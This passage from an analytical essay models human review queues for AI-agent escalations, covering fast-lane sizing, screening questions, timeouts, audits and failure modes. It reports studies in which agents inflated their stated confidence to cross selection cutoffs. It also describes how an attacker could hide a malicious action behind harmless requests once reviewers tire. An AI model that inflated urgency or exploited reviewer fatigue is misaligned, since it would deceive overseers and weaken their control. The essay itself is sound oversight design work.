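| No fast lane | – | 18.0 minutes for everyone |
| 1% | 0.7 minutes | 18.2 minutes |
| 10% | 0.8 minutes | 19.9 minutes |
| 50% | 1.4 minutes | 34.7 minutes |
| 90% | 5.3 minutes | 132.6 minutes |

Requests in the slow lane always wait 25 times as long as those in the fast lane, because the reviewers have only 4% of their time free. The average wait across all requests is 18 minutes in every row, because labelling requests doesn't shorten the queue.

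If software settled one request in ten without a person, the average wait would fall from 18 minutes to four. Adding a sixth reviewer instead would cut it to 1.7 minutes. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of escalations to a pool of experts, allows the harm from congestion to grow faster than the queue. If that is realistic, sending people fewer requests would help even more than these averages suggest.

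Real escalations may be harder to handle than those in the model. A faulty update could make 40 agents escalate in the same minute, and five reviewers would need about half an hour to clear the messages. Software that groups the 40 messages as one problem would help more than any priority label.

### Which labelling does least harm

Suppose one request in every 100 is critical, perhaps because an agent is deleting files, and costs $100 for each minute it waits. The other 99 each cost $1 a minute in idle time. The next table multiplies these costs by the waits.

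| Share in the fast lane | Cost per 100 requests if the critical one is in the fast lane | Cost if it is in the slow lane |
|---|---|---|
| No fast lane | $3,590 | $3,590 |
| 1% | $1,880 | $3,610 |
| 50% | $1,940 | $5,240 |
| 90% | $2,330 | $14,930 |

The best labelling puts only critical requests in the fast lane. A much wider lane adds little delay for them as long as they are in it. The main risk is that a critical request is left outside, where it waits more than two hours if the lane holds 90% of the other requests. In this model, a fast lane helps critical requests on average only if it includes a larger share of them than of all requests. A lane with 90% of all requests but 85% of the critical ones is therefore worse for them than no lane.

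Pausing the agent costs less than any of these arrangements. If a pause reduced the critical request's cost to $1 a minute, like the others, 100 requests would cost about $1,800 with no fast lane.

When there are more than two kinds of request and all take equally long to handle, the one that costs the most per minute of waiting should go first. If handling times differ, the first should be the one with the highest cost per minute divided by handling time. The Technion notes prove this rule for a single reviewer. For example, a request that costs $3 per minute of waiting and takes two minutes to handle goes ahead of one that costs $5 and takes four. The rule assumes that every minute of waiting costs the same, so it doesn't suit a request with a deadline.

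### Setting up the lane

An organisation first needs a delay curve for each kind of request. Its logs should record when the agent raised the request, when a reviewer opened it, when the decision took effect and what harm the delay caused. When damage is already under way, the logs may show the curve's slope directly, as files deleted per second or dollars spent per minute. Recording the delay in steps of work as well as minutes would show how far the results of Gulati and colleagues apply.

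To measure the effect of speed, an organisation can compare requests that arrived when the queue was short with those that arrived when it was long. This is better than comparing quick answers with slow ones, which would be confounded by severity. Queue length affects a request's wait but is usually unrelated to its content, although a single fault that floods the queue would break that assumption. For requests where the agent has safely stopped, the organisation can even randomise the order.

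The next step is to set a ceiling on the share of requests in the fast lane. Suppose a screen for escalations worked as well as the opening questions in the four English ambulance services. With 2.4% of requests in the lane, it would catch 68.2% of the critical ones, and critical requests would wait 6.4 minutes on average, including those it missed. Widening the lane to 6.3% would cut that average to 5.0 minutes, but widening it to 23.6% would cut only another 24 seconds. A ceiling of 5% to 10% therefore looks sensible for this queue. Reaching it should prompt someone to review the criteria, but real emergencies should still enter the lane.

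The screen itself should ask for facts. Three questions cover most cases:

1. Is the agent, or anything it started, still changing something?
2. When does the situation become impossible to reverse, or the deadline impossible to meet?
3. Could a person come to harm?

Software can often answer the first two questions from system records, without relying on the agent's opinion. "Is this risky?" is a worse question because reviewers disagree about the answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 agent actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more, but they would still have different tolerances for risk.

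Risky actions should pause before they join the queue, with a rule for what happens if nobody answers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, refuses an action if no reviewer can decide while it is still reversible. For example, it holds a purchase order of €50,000 or more for ten minutes, then denies it if nobody has decided. If the five reviewers worked in order of arrival with that limit, about one request in 20 would expire unread, and the others would wait less than four minutes on average. That may be a good trade-off for purchase orders, but an agent that kept resubmitting expired requests would restore much of the reviewers' workload.

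Automatic refusals also need a limit. Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Otherwise, an agent could spend hours trying one forbidden action after another.

Requests outside the fast lane should get a fuller assessment before they reach a reviewer. Software can collect the relevant records, merge duplicates and settle routine cases. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. A request should keep its place in the queue during this assessment, as it does in Category 2 segmentation.

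*SARC* warns against asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable, because this check is slow and as unpredictable as the agent. The warning makes sense for the three opening questions, which fixed rules can usually answer. It is less convincing for the fuller assessment, because Anthropic's model-based check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Some evidence suggests that concentrating reviewers' attention helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which sending reviewers selected cases, instead of all of them, raised the detection rate by about 15% for the same human effort and a false alarm rate of 1%. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the agent or reverse its work, because otherwise a quick reply only meets the response-time target.

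Finally, somebody has to audit both lanes. Checking the fast lane shows how many requests didn't need to be there. The slow lane is harder to check because critical requests are rare there. If one slow-lane request in 1,000 is critical, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of containing any. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known failures among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. Planting them before the screening step would test that step too.

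### How the lane goes wrong

| Failure | Sign in the records |
|---|---|
| Agents exaggerate urgency | More requests claim to be urgent, and audits confirm a smaller share of the claims |
| The middle category swells | One category holds most requests, and reviewers start choosing within it by rules of their own |
| Reviewers hurry to meet a time limit | Decisions get shorter and approvals more common as the queue grows, many decisions come just before the limit, and planted failures get through |
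| Critical requests land in the slow lane | Losses trace back to requests that were waiting there |

There is indirect but worrying evidence that AI agents would exaggerate urgency. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested how agents report confidence in their own answers. When selection depended on stated confidence, the same agents with the same evidence raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of those eligible moved above the cutoff. A payment rule that rewards accurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The agents needed no training to do this, only a description of the rule. An agent that knows "urgent" brings a faster answer may well do the same.

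Exaggerating doesn't always help agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents who misreported their preferences often got better partners under a simple allocation rule but did worse under a more complicated one. But complicated rules would be a poor safeguard, because more capable models are less likely to be confused by them.

People exaggerate urgency too. *The Assessor's Dilemma* (Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues, 2020) studied software testers who overstate a bug's priority to get it fixed sooner. In the researchers' survey of 152 engineers, described on the project's *priority inflation site*, about a quarter of those who answered said this happened frequently on their projects, and another 64% said occasionally. In the researchers' simulations, testers did best by exaggerating even when a separate team caught 90% of the false labels. Honesty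 became the best strategy when the developer who fixed the bug judged its priority afterwards and a false label reduced the tester's reputation by 20%, which affected how soon their later bugs were fixed.

An organisation could apply the same idea to agents, but a penalty for false alarms may teach an agent to keep quiet about a real one, which would usually be worse. It is safer to take the answers from system records where possible and penalise only claims that the agent had good reason to know were false.

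England's ambulance calls remain better evidence about a growing middle category than anything from software. *Bug Priority Change* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) examined 32 open-source projects and found that people had changed the priority of only 8.3% of bugs. That suggests a first label tends to stick, whether or not it was right, but it doesn't show whether bugs piled up in the middle. In the worked queue, suppose a top lane holds 1% of requests and a middle lane grows from 49% to 89%. The middle lane's average wait rises from 1.4 minutes to 5.4, and the few requests left at the bottom wait more than two hours. Splitting the middle lane by how much each minute of delay matters would help, if the records can identify the requests for which it matters most.

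Time limits tempt reviewers to skim because saving a little time on each request shortens waits so much. If the five reviewers cut their average handling time of four minutes by 24 seconds, the average wait would drop from 18 minutes to less than four. A manager looking only at waits would see a large improvement, even if the reviewers had stopped reading the last paragraph of every request.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands didn't put people under a time limit. Its testers were least likely to refuse after 50 or more requests. Each reviewer in the example queue would reach 50 in about three and a half hours.

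Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then steadily less so. When the software sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't prove it. The simulation also suggests that an attacker could hide a malicious action behind harmless requests. With 50 harmless requests, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the software escalated most routine actions, but never if it escalated about a quarter of them.

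*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers, rather than letting the quality of decisions fall unnoticed.

Critical requests in the slow lane are the hardest failure to detect, because nobody knows they are critical until something is lost. No screen catches every critical request. Anthropic's automatic check still missed 7% of outside testers' simulated attacks after the testers had helped strengthen it. If a screen for escalations missed the same share and the fast lane held 5% of requests, the missed ones would account for about two-thirds of critical requests' total waiting time. Repeating the three questions every few minutes would catch some of them, such as a deletion whose undo window is about to close or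 an agent that has started work again.
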